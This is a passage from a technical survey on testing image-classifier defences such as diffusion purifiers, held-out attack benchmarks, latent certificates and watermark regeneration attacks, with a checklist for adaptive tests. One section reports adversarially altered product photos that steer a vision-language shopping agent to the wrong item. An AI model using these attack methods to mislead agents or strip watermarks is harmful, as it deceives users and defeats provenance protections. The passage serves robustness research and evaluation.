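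Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was much weaker than plain PGD here. With surrogate gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.84% under PGD. One likely reason is that AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as it has fooled the model once. Against a randomised defence, that success may be luck, and the model may classify the same image correctly on the next run. Kang and colleagues kept optimising images that had already fooled the model, so that those images would fool it more reliably.

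Kang and colleagues' extra loss addresses a different concern, that the classifier's gradient fades over such a long chain. It pushes the images in the denoising sequence away from their counterparts in the noising sequence, which gives the attack an objective at intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues worried about the averaging in EOT, because if one group of random runs is vulnerable to one change and another group to a conflicting change, a change based on the average of their gradients may fool neither. Their attack estimates which runs share a weakness and gives those runs more weight.

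Kassis and colleagues re-implemented both attacks with corrected gradients and concluded that neither improves on the standard attack. Their majority-vote results support this conclusion. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% under both the standard attack and the one with the extra loss, and 38.28% under the selective one. With the any-of-ten rule, however, it was 17.19% under the standard attack and 10.16% under the selective one. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 images and is fairly unlikely to be chance. It therefore makes sense to run both attacks when a single failure of the defence is enough for the attacker.

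The 17.19% probably also overstates what an attacker can achieve by submitting one image ten times. The attack checked ten new runs after each of up to 100 iterations and stopped at the first failure, so it could have hundreds of chances to succeed by luck. When Kassis and colleagues instead purified only the finished image, 20 times, the same classifier kept 35.16% accuracy. That attack ran for only 20 iterations, so a longer one would probably have lowered the figure. Accuracy against an attacker with about ten submissions is likely to fall between the two figures.

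Randomness accounts for much of the robustness that DiffPure originally seemed to have. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, replacing the random denoising with a deterministic version lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to 39.86%. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) found that the gain from purification on CIFAR-10 was only 23.7% after controlling for randomness. It also found that purified images are further from the clean originals in pixel distance than the attacked images are, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that purification simply removes the attack.

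### The low-frequency attack

Majority voting restored some of DiffPure's robustness, but only against norm-bounded noise. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so it disrupts fine patterns much more than smooth ones. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, by adapting a method for removing watermarks from images.

The attack uses filters, which replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere and would visibly ruin the picture before it changed the label. This attack learns separate weights for every pixel, so it can alter some areas strongly and leave others almost untouched. It applies several such filters in a row, written B, and also learns a direct change δ, which the filters spread over nearby pixels. It minimises

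$$\ell\big(B(x+\delta),\,y\big) + c\cdot\max\{\text{LPIPS}(x,\,B(x+\delta)) - 0.05,\ 0\}$$

The first term is small when the defended classifier gives the correct label y a low average probability over many purifications. The second term penalises images whose LPIPS distance from the original exceeds 0.05, and the attack discards any result still over that limit.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 runs kept 2.73% accuracy with the smaller classifier and 3.13% with the larger one. Under the same vote, the larger classifier had kept 47.72% against AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight runs, DiffPure kept 0% with all three classifiers. GDMP kept at most 0.39% on either dataset.

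The comparison between 47.72% and 3.13% shows that DiffPure's partial success against pixel noise doesn't extend to smooth changes. This is a serious problem for a defence whose main attraction was that it should work against any attack. The comparison doesn't show that the low-frequency attack is a better search, because the two figures come from different admissible sets. Kassis and colleagues relied on the LPIPS limit and sample pictures to show that the images still look right, and didn't have people label them. With accuracy this close to zero, labellers would have to reject a large share of the images to change the conclusion.

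### MimicDiffusion

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only to guide the denoising. This is meant to preserve the picture's content without copying any of its pixels. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67% with the smaller WideResNet.

In this design, the input affects the output only through the guidance. A gradient that omits the guidance contains no useful information, so the original test hardly attacked the defence. Kassis and colleagues included the missing gradients and ran AutoAttack with 128 EOT samples. Accuracy fell to 2.73% when a single failure in 128 runs counted as a successful attack.

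That re-test changed both the gradients and the counting rule, so the majority-vote result, 25.78%, is a fairer measure of how much the gradients matter. With the larger classifier and a 128-run vote, MimicDiffusion kept 27.73% accuracy, less than DiffPure (47.72%) and GDMP (32.81%), the earlier defences it had seemed to beat by a wide margin.

### Compression-based purifiers

Some purifiers have withstood attacks better. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress an image with a neural network and reconstruct it before classification. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attack. Some networks then replace the lost detail with plausible invented detail, such as new leaf texture on a tree. The researchers call this property realism.

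One network, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which allows a direct comparison between levels of realism. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images that first pass through CRDR, under a PGD attack with exact gradients and a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| CRDR setting | Unaltered images | 10 PGD steps | 50 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low realism | 46.14% | 16.24% | 9.38% | 7.68% |
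| High realism | 62.02% | 36.10% | 23.30% | 19.22% |

Realistic reconstructions were harder to attack. The classifier is also more accurate on realistic images before any attack, which explains part of the gap, but the high-realism version kept 31% of its original accuracy after 400 steps, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. CRDR is deterministic, so resubmission and EOT don't affect these figures. It is also fast enough to test on thousands of images. Räber and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to process 100 images with CRDR, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier took over an hour.

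The table also shows that a short attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. Räber and colleagues used ten steps in their main comparison, after which high-realism CRDR seems almost twice as robust as it does after 400. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point between 200 and 400 steps, so this particular attack had nearly converged.

They argue that the robustness is real and not the result of *gradient masking*, in which a defence gives the attacker useless gradients without removing the model's mistakes. Their best evidence is that 400 steps at 16/255 reduced high-realism CRDR to 1.30%, which would have been impossible with useless gradients. At that larger limit, though, approximate gradients sometimes worked better than exact ones, so some masking probably remains and a better attack may lower the scores further.

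Another compression network, Hyperprior, is a clear case of gradient masking. Its accuracy was 78.92% after a 400-step attack at 4/255, almost the same as its 79.20% on unaltered images. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with random numbers, the attack did no worse. They then trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradients in the attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

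Purifiers don't reliably make an adversarially trained classifier more robust. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models, and this lowered the accuracy of all 11. Wang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 60.0% accuracy under attack by itself. With DiffPure in front, it was correct in only 51.75% of runs under the strongest attack, and for nearly two-thirds of images, at least one run in ten failed.

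### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in AI agents rather than classifiers. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a web shop with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of a wrong product and alters it so that the agent picks that product instead. The changes can be as large as 64/255, which is easy to see, and the attacker designs them to survive JPEG compression and resizing. Two annotators recognised the altered products at least as accurately as the unaltered ones.

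One diffusion purifier, a fast version of Divide-and-Conquer, kept the agent's accuracy at 85.0% on 60 attacked pages. Simple defences such as JPEG compression or added noise kept it at 40.0% at most when Lin and colleagues chose settings that lowered accuracy on unaltered pages no more than the purifier did. Stronger JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier. Matching defences on this loss is good practice, because almost any purifier looks better beside a simple defence on a weak setting.

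The attacker in this test knew the agent's model but not that a purifier was in use. The 85.0% is therefore more comparable to the early results for GDMP, which kept 90.06% against an attack that ignored it but 19.53% once Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients. Attackers of agents also do better when they know the defence. Lin and colleagues cite an attack on Qwen3-VL whose success rate fell from 93.3% to 21.6% when the defender used JPEG compression. The rate rose to 53.3% when the attacker optimised the image with the compression included.

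The study also found a loss of accuracy that tests on classifiers would miss. Many purifiers shrink every image to the diffusion model's size, often 256 by 256 pixels, which hardly matters for a photograph of a dog but makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image lowered accuracy by 35.7 points before any attack. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs, but by 10.8 points when the agent averaged the scores of four runs.

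### Checklist for an adaptive test

1. **Fix the decision rule first.** State how many times the defence purifies each image, how it combines the answers, and how many times the attacker can submit.
2. **Measure accuracy on unaltered images under the same rule,** at the resolution that the real system uses.
3. **Compute gradients through the whole defence with checkpointing,** including any guidance. Each recomputed image should match the saved one exactly. If checkpointing isn't possible, Lee and Kim recommend the surrogate process over the adjoint method.
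4. **Add EOT samples until repeated gradient estimates agree.** Kassis and colleagues suggest 10 as a practical default on CIFAR-10 and at least 64 when accuracy matters most.
5. **Run both PGD and AutoAttack,** continue after the first failure, and add steps until accuracy stops falling.
6. **Try attacks that don't use the defence's own gradients,** such as images made against the bare classifier, a network trained to imitate the purifier, and a query attack.
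7. **Save the finished images and score them on new random runs.** Failures seen during the search shouldn't count.
8. **Repeat the test with larger, smoother changes,** using the low-frequency attack or one of the diffusion attacks, and have people check the labels.

### Signs that a test is too weak

- **An attack that ignores the defence does better than one that uses its gradients.** At 4/255, images made against the bare classifier reduced Hyperprior to 48.76%, while the attack with full access left it at 78.84%.
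- **Random numbers work as well as the gradient,** as they did for Hyperprior.
- **Accuracy stays high as the limit grows.** Hyperprior still kept 77.84% after 400 steps at 16/255, where both versions of CRDR were close to zero.
- **An approximate gradient beats an exact one.** Liu and colleagues' supposedly exact gradients left DiffPure at 62.11%, well above the 46.84% that Lee and Kim had already reached with an approximation. The likeliest explanation is a fault in the code.
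- **Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops,** as it was for CRDR after ten steps.
- **The score changes noticeably when the tester purifies the same attack images again,** which means that one run per image is too few.
- **The defence loses almost nothing under attack.** MimicDiffusion's 92.67% should have prompted a check of whether any gradient was reaching the input.

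## Testing whether a defence holds against attacks it was not built for

When developers train a defence on certain kinds of attack images, a high score on more images of those kinds doesn't show that the model can handle other attacks. Testing this requires *held-out attacks*, which the developers did not use to train or tune the defence. The attacker can still know the defence and compute gradients through it, as in any adaptive test.

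### Learning the generator instead of the class

Generators tend to leave traces in their images, such as slightly softened texture. Suppose an attacker uses a generator to give dogs in pictures cat-like fur, and a developer adds these pictures to the training set with the label "dog". The network could learn to recognise dogs whatever their fur looks like. It could also learn a shortcut and ignore fur only when the image has the generator's soft texture. Both work equally well on the training attacks, but a second generator that leaves different traces would still fool a network that uses the shortcut.

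Some attacks may make such shortcuts easier to learn. The StyleGAN attack by Poursaeed and colleagues pushes each image towards the class that the classifier finds least likely. If that class is nearly always "fire engine" for dogs, the classifier can infer "dog" from the generator's traces combined with a hint of fire engine.

A tester can check whether a defence depends on the generator used in training by keeping the attack method fixed and changing only the generator. Suppose an ordinary model keeps 10% accuracy against a method run with either generator A or generator B. After training on images from A, it keeps 70% against A and 25% against B. Training raised accuracy by 60 points against A but only 15 against B, so most of the gain depended on A. Without the scores from before training, the lower accuracy against B could be explained by B making stronger attacks.

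### Splitting generators, methods and strengths

The table gives one possible split. The generators and methods are examples, and what matters is that they differ between columns.

| | Training | Tuning | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion | A diffusion model that works directly on pixels | BigGAN, and a text-to-image model with its own autoencoder |
| Attack method | Inversion and latent optimisation | Steered sampling | Latent search, caption search, and the training method on a new generator |
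| Strength | Medium | Weak and medium | Weak, medium and stronger than in training |
| Source photographs or labels | First set | Second set | Third set |
| When developers see the scores | At any time | At any time | After they have fixed the defence |

Different attacks can use the same generator. DiffAttack, ACA and Shaar and colleagues' autoencoder attack all produce their images with Stable Diffusion's decoder. If a developer trains a defence on one of these attacks and tests it on another, the attack method changes, but the images probably still share many of the traces the decoder leaves.

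Because attack strengths have no common scale across generators and methods, a workable rule is to strengthen each attack until people give the intended label to only, say, 90% of its images, and to use that setting as the maximum. Testing at several strengths is necessary because results at a single strength can mislead. In an early version of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that a model trained on l2 noise seemed to resist small image warps but failed against large ones.

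If developers change the defence after seeing the final scores, those attacks have become tuning attacks, and the next version needs new ones.

### ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built the best-developed example of this design, ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries"). Its latest version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. None uses a generative model, because the researchers consider such attacks hard to limit precisely and prone to instability. A good score is therefore not evidence of robustness to generated images, but the benchmark's method of separating attacks applies equally well to attacks that use generative models.

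Each attack is a function A that takes a photograph x and some settings δ and returns an altered image. PGD searches for the settings that cause a mistake:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The norm here limits the settings, and the pixels may change by much more. Eight core attacks form the final test:

- **JPEG** changes the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store the image.
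- **Elastic** warps the image smoothly.
- **Wood** overlays concentric waves that look like wood grain.
- **Glitch** greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- **Kaleidoscope** overlays coloured polygons.
- **Pixel** averages the colours within square blocks.
- **Snow** adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each one.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the image with patterned noise.

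Developers may tune on the other eleven, which include fog, blur and whirlpool-like distortion, but may not train on the core eight.

Every attack has a low, a medium and a high setting, which for JPEG are 1/255, 3/255 and 6/255. The main score, UA2, is the model's average accuracy over the eight core attacks at the medium setting. The early version set its range of strengths by an explicit rule. The range started at the highest strength at which a model trained against the attack was still about as accurate under attack as an ordinary model was on unattacked images. It ended at the lowest strength that either cut the trained model's accuracy below 25% or produced images that confused people.

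For the latest version, Kang and colleagues had four people label each image made at the medium setting and took the majority vote. The raters chose the correct class for 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and raters marked another 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. A model that matched people would score only about 80% on Glitch. The true figures may be lower for every attack, because Kang and colleagues told raters that one of the listed labels was present and asked them to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary.

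The search for bad settings is essential to the benchmark, because a held-out test that applied its distortions at random would have ranked two of the models in the wrong order. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% and one trained on l2 noise averaged 43.2%. With optimised settings, the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the l2-trained one to 13.9%.

### How norm-trained models fared

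The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet. The l-infinity column gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and the last column is UA2.

| Model and training | Unaltered | l-infinity noise | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | All eight, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity limit 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, l2 limit 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 13.9 |
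| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity limit 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, l-infinity limit 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no attacks in training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no attacks in training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 27.7 |

Norm training helps a ResNet-50 against unforeseen attacks, but larger, more recent networks trained without attacks score higher than the norm-trained ResNets. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness to l-infinity noise, yet its average score is nearly twice that of the l-infinity-trained ResNet-50. Kang and colleagues conclude that norm robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

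They also recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l-infinity training, but the ResNet-50 results support this less than the averages suggest. The l2-trained network averages 13.9% and the l-infinity-trained network 10.0%, but the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the averages are 10.2% and 10.4%. The JPEG attack makes many small changes across the image, much like norm-bounded noise, so doing well on it may require little generalisation. A held-out set should contain attacks that differ in kind from the training attacks, and the report should give a score for each one.

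DINOv2's first place is also uncertain. Its accuracy against l-infinity noise fell from 15.3% to 0.0% when Kang and colleagues replaced PGD with the two stronger Auto-PGD searches from AutoAttack. The eight core attacks also use ordinary PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's 27.7% accuracy against them too.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained on one very broad kind of attack instead of several kinds. Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), is ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS limit in place of the norm limit.

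The exact search is too slow to repeat throughout training, so PAT uses a faster version of the penalty-based attack, which maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. The faster version uses a fixed schedule for the penalty's weight and skips the final step that would pull the image back inside the limit. Some training images therefore lie slightly outside the limit, which matters little in training but would be unacceptable in a test.

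The test of PAT used 100 ImageNet classes and five attacks that were not used in training. "Survived all five" is the share of images the model labelled correctly under every one of them.

| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | Survived all five | Full LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
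| l2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT's advantage over l2 training comes from warping and recolouring, since l2 training does slightly better against the other three.

The five attacks differ less from PAT's training than they appear to. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to the l2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to their full LPIPS attack. PAT had therefore trained on a set of images that covers much of what those attacks can do, even though it never trained on the attacks themselves. None of the five attacks used a generative model, and a dog redrawn in another pose would usually lie well outside that set.

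The last column also shows that a defence can depend heavily on the search method used in training. A model trained against the quick attack was only 2.4% accurate against the full version, although both attacks measure distance with LPIPS.

Later work measured a smaller advantage for PAT. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that PAT's mean accuracy against attacks not used in training was 46.4%, compared with 31.5% for l2 training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues measured 26.2% for PAT and 25.0% for the best l2-trained model. (Their text gives the best norm-trained score as 22.6%, which doesn't match their results table.) Kang and colleagues' l2 model was less accurate on unaltered images than Laidlaw and colleagues' model, so it had probably trained on larger changes. This may explain part of the narrower gap.

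*R-LPIPS* (2023) replaced LPIPS with a perceptual distance that was itself designed to resist adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, PAT was relatively robust to attacks limited by LPIPS but highly vulnerable to the same attacks limited by the new distance. Larger changes to the images could explain part of the drop, because equal limits under the two distances may allow changes of different sizes. Even so, PAT's robustness depended heavily on which distance was used to limit the attack.

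LPIPS may not even be the main reason that PAT works. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, kept PAT's penalty but measured the change with plain l2 distance:

$$\max_\delta\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2$$

Their average accuracy against unseen attacks was 5.9% higher than that of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 3.2% higher on 100 ImageNet classes. They adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the comparison fairer.

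Their explanation concerns how far the attack moves each image. An ordinary PGD attack usually moves every image by about the full limit. With a penalty, the attack stops when moving one more unit would raise the loss by only λ, so images that the model classifies confidently move a long way and images that it already gets wrong hardly move. If L(ε) is the highest loss within distance ε, then at the stopping point

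$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \lambda, \qquad L(\varepsilon + \Delta) \approx L(\varepsilon) + \lambda\Delta$$

The loss therefore rises slowly just beyond the changes seen in training, which gives some protection against other attacks of similar size. The approximation holds only for small Δ, so it is weak evidence of protection against a redrawn image, which may differ from its source by many times as much.

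### Training on generated attacks

The most direct defence against a generative attack is to add its images to the training set. This worked well in the MNIST experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues described earlier. But training and testing used the same attack and the same kind of generator, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier became better at recognising digits or learned to recognise the GAN's traces.

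Poursaeed and colleagues report that training on images from their StyleGAN attack improved accuracy on clean images, whereas training on norm-bounded attacks usually lowers it. They attribute the gain to the attack images staying close to real ones. The gain is a good reason to use the images as extra training data, but accuracy on clean images doesn't measure resistance to attacks made with a second generator.

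*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tests adversarial training against a diffusion attack. The attack puts a made-up word into the prompt "chest X-ray image of … pathology" and adjusts the text encoder until Stable Diffusion's reconstruction of the X-ray fools the classifier, while the diffusion model and classifier stay fixed. As a defence, the researchers added attacked X-rays to the training set with their original disease labels and retrained the classifier.

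They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a disease than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for a classifier that looks for several diseases. Before retraining, its AUROC on unattacked X-rays was 0.799.

| Defence | Diffusion attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner (another pixel attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
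| None | 0.444 | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| JPEG compression | 0.465 | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| Training with 50% attacked images | 0.494 | 0.577 | 0.575 |
| Training with 75% attacked images | 0.536 | 0.599 | 0.599 |

The best defence recovered about a quarter of the performance lost to the diffusion attack, leaving the classifier only slightly better than guessing. The researchers tested it on the same diffusion attack and three pixel attacks, but not on attacks made with a second generator. If the training set contained only diffusion attacks, the improvement against pixel attacks suggests that the model learned more than Stable Diffusion's traces.

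Incorrect labels may have limited the gain. A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of attacked images in a single-disease test, but for only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. If the training images were similar, about a quarter may have had labels that no longer fitted. People should therefore check the labels of generated images before training as well as before testing.

### Certification over latents

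Training on sampled attacks gives no guarantee about the ones it missed. A certificate can cover every image that a generator makes from a range of latents. Wong and Kolter, whose certified MNIST classifier Song and colleagues attacked, proposed such *learned perturbation sets* in 2020. They start with pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting, and train a generator g to turn the original x into the altered version with the help of a latent z. The permitted set is then

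$$S(x) = \{g(x,z) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

and a certificate states that the classifier gives the correct label y to everything in it:

$$f(g(x,z)) = y \quad \text{for every } \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The latent ball is an ordinary l2 ball, so randomised smoothing works in it, with noise of standard deviation σ added to the latent instead of the pixels. If the most common label has probability at least p, above one half, the smoothed prediction can't change within a latent distance of

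$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 0.99, R is about 2.3σ. The latent change may correspond to a large change in pixels, such as a shadow moving across the scene.

This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs both x and z to generate its noisy copies. In use, the defender receives only a finished image and has to estimate x and z, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that estimate. Methods that track how much the output of f can change don't need the estimate, because f classifies the finished image directly, but their bounds tend to become very loose when the calculation also includes a large generator.

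A certificate over latents also says nothing about real images that the generator can't make. Suppose the classifier has a certificate for a share a of test images, and the generator can reproduce a share c of the altered images that attackers actually submit. In the worst case, every image outside the generator's reach is one that would otherwise have been safe, so the guaranteed accuracy is only

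$$\max(a + c - 1,\ 0)$$

With a = 60% and c = 95%, at least 55% of the submitted images are safe. With c = 50%, the guarantee falls to 10%.

Generators rarely reproduce an image exactly, so c may be close to zero unless the proof also allows for a small pixel error around every generated image. But the actual error can be far too large for such a proof to cover. On a 224-by-224 image, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone introduces an l2 error of about 20, roughly 19 times the largest average certified radius that Ghiasi and colleagues reported for natural ImageNet images.

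A tester can estimate coverage using real pairs of original and altered images that the generator did not train on. For each pair, the tester searches the latent ball for the closest match to the altered image and records the remaining error. If all 300 randomly chosen pairs match closely enough, the generator probably fails to cover less than 1% of pairs. This estimate applies only to pairs drawn in the same way, and an attacker would look for alterations that the generator does not cover.

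A larger latent ball improves coverage but can include images of another class. The certificate would then guarantee the wrong label for those images, as norm certificates did for some of Tramèr and colleagues' edited digits.

### Weaknesses shared within a family

All these tests attack one defence at a time. An attacker who can't reach a private defence may be able to practise on a public one of the same kind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how well this works. (They are not the Wang, Fu and colleagues who wrote *DiffHammer*.)

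In their main experiment, each system was a purifier followed by the same ordinary ResNet-50. The attacker ran 40 steps of PGD through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. The attack averaged gradients over five random runs and changed no pixel value by more than 4/255. The researchers then gave the images to eight other purifiers, with no further queries or adjustment. The table shows the percentage of 500 images that each system misclassified.

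| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the bare classifier | PGD through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |
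| Average | 7.3 | 16.5 | 79.5 |

Wang and colleagues give the average attack success as 80.4%, but that includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier. They also say that every system labelled the test images correctly before the attack, but the "no attack" column shows errors. Neither problem much changes the result that an attack that ignored purification had almost no effect on DiffPure, while one prepared on a simpler related system fooled it most of the time.

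The choice of practice defence strongly affects how well an attack works against other defences. Images made through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain this with maps of the pixels whose changes survive each purifier. Changes survive a weak purifier almost everywhere in the image, so an attack made through one can rely on pixels that a stronger purifier would clean. An attack made through a strong purifier has to use pixels whose changes survive both.

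The attacker in this experiment had a significant advantage, because the practice system contained the target's own classifier. A private system would probably use a different classifier from the one the attacker practised on, and the attack would probably succeed less often. But sharing the classifier can't explain the whole result, because the mean-filter attack had the same advantage and mostly failed against the diffusion purifiers.

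Attacks transferred far less between adversarially trained classifiers than between purifiers. Among four RobustBench classifiers with different architectures, images made to attack one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% when tested on the model they were made to attack. The 5.8% rate is still higher than the 2.8% for PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three other ordinary classifiers. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", therefore describes purifiers much better than adversarially trained classifiers.

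Results were mixed for robust image encoders inside a vision-language model. Attacks built against one encoder, FARE, caused wrong answers 13.8% of the time with FARE and 11.6% of the time with another encoder, SimCLIP. Attacks built directly against SimCLIP were only slightly more effective on it, causing wrong answers 12.8% of the time.

Given these results, any held-out test of a purifier can include a quick attack in which the tester prepares adversarial images on a public purifier and submits them unchanged to the one being tested. This took Wang and colleagues 2.3 minutes per image. The results also imply that switching at random among purifiers adds little protection, because one image may fool most of them. A defender could instead combine different families of defence, such as a purifier and an adversarially trained classifier, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether attacks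 transfer between families. They also used only norm-bounded changes, so it remains open whether an image redrawn to fool one purifier would fool the others.

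## Testing watermarks and protective image noise against regeneration

The purifiers described so far protect a classifier by removing an attacker's faint noise. An attacker can also use them to remove a defender's faint signal, such as a watermark or noise meant to stop image generators from editing or imitating a picture. In a *regeneration attack*, the attacker removes such a signal by redrawing the picture with a generative model.

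Someone attacking a classifier can study the finished defence before acting. With watermarks and protective noise, the defender has to act first, because nobody can change the signal in a picture that is already online. The attacker can then regenerate the picture with any model, including one released years later.

### How a watermark test scores detection

Many watermarks carry a message of k bits. The detector reads a message from the picture and counts how many bits match the expected one. An unmarked picture matches each bit half the time by chance, so the probability that it matches at least m of them is

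$$\sum_{i=m}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,2^{-k}$$

For a 100-bit message and a threshold of 66 matches, this false-alarm rate is about 0.09%, and the detector can misread up to 34 bits and still recognise the watermark. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarks, sets its thresholds with this kind of calculation. Evaluators fix the false-alarm rate and report the *detection rate*, the share of watermarked pictures that the detector still recognises after the attack.

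An attacker could always win by painting the picture black, so a test also has to measure how much the attack damages the picture.

### WAVES

*WAVES* (An, Ding et al., 2024) tested three watermarks that hide the signal in different places. StegaStamp adds it to a finished picture, using a network trained so that the signal survives printing and photographing. Stable Signature retrains the image generator's decoder so that every picture it produces is marked. Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the starting noise of a diffusion model, and its detector runs the diffusion process backwards to check for that pattern.

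The benchmark has 26 attacks, most of them at several strengths, and uses pictures from three sources. The attackers mostly know nothing about the watermark. The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strengths of each attack.

| Attack | StegaStamp | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99.8% | 92.9% | 79.3% | 0.26–0.28 |
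| Added noise | 100% | 98.0% | 87.0% | 0.36–0.40 |
| Cropping and resizing | 54.0% | 33.2% | 99.5% | 0.45–0.46 |
| One pass through an autoencoder | 100% | 83.2% | 51.6% | 0.34–0.35 |
| One diffusion regeneration | 94.3% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Four diffusion regenerations | 90.9% | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.44–0.48 |

Stable Signature ranks first under cropping but last under regeneration. JPEG compression and noise produce the same order as regeneration, but with a much smaller gap. Stable Signature survived JPEG compression 79% of the time, and a buyer who saw that result would not expect one regeneration to remove practically every mark. Regeneration reduced image quality about as much as JPEG compression did, so greater damage to the pictures does not explain the difference.

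Quality loss combines eight measures, including PSNR, LPIPS and FID. An and colleagues rescaled each measure so that the 10th percentile of all attacked pictures scores 0.1 and the 90th scores 0.9. They ranked attacks by how much quality was lost when detection fell to 95%, and then to 70%, so an attack can't rank well by badly damaging the picture. Blurring, for example, reduced detection of Stable Signature to 0%, but with a quality loss of 1.20. Because the scale is relative, readers can't tell from a score of 0.3 whether a picture is still usable, and adding harsher attacks to the pool would lower the scores of the existing ones.

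The older tests missed the problem because they used JPEG compression, cropping and noise, which damage the original pixels without replacing all of them. In regeneration, the model draws a new picture from its own code for the original, so any part of the signal that the code leaves out is lost. Stable Signature is an extreme case because its mark comes from one particular decoder, and the attacker's model uses a different one. Developers had also trained StegaStamp and Stable Signature to survive a list of ordinary distortions, so testing them on similar distortions revealed little about other attacks. An and colleagues suggest adding regeneration to the training.

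### The "Erasing the Invisible" competition

StegaStamp was the most robust of the three watermarks in WAVES, but none of the attacks were designed specifically against it. A competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference tested what happens when attackers can design such attacks. Erasing the Invisible, the competition's website, describes two tracks. In the black-box track, competitors received only the watermarked pictures, while in the "beige-box" track they also learned which watermarking method each picture used.

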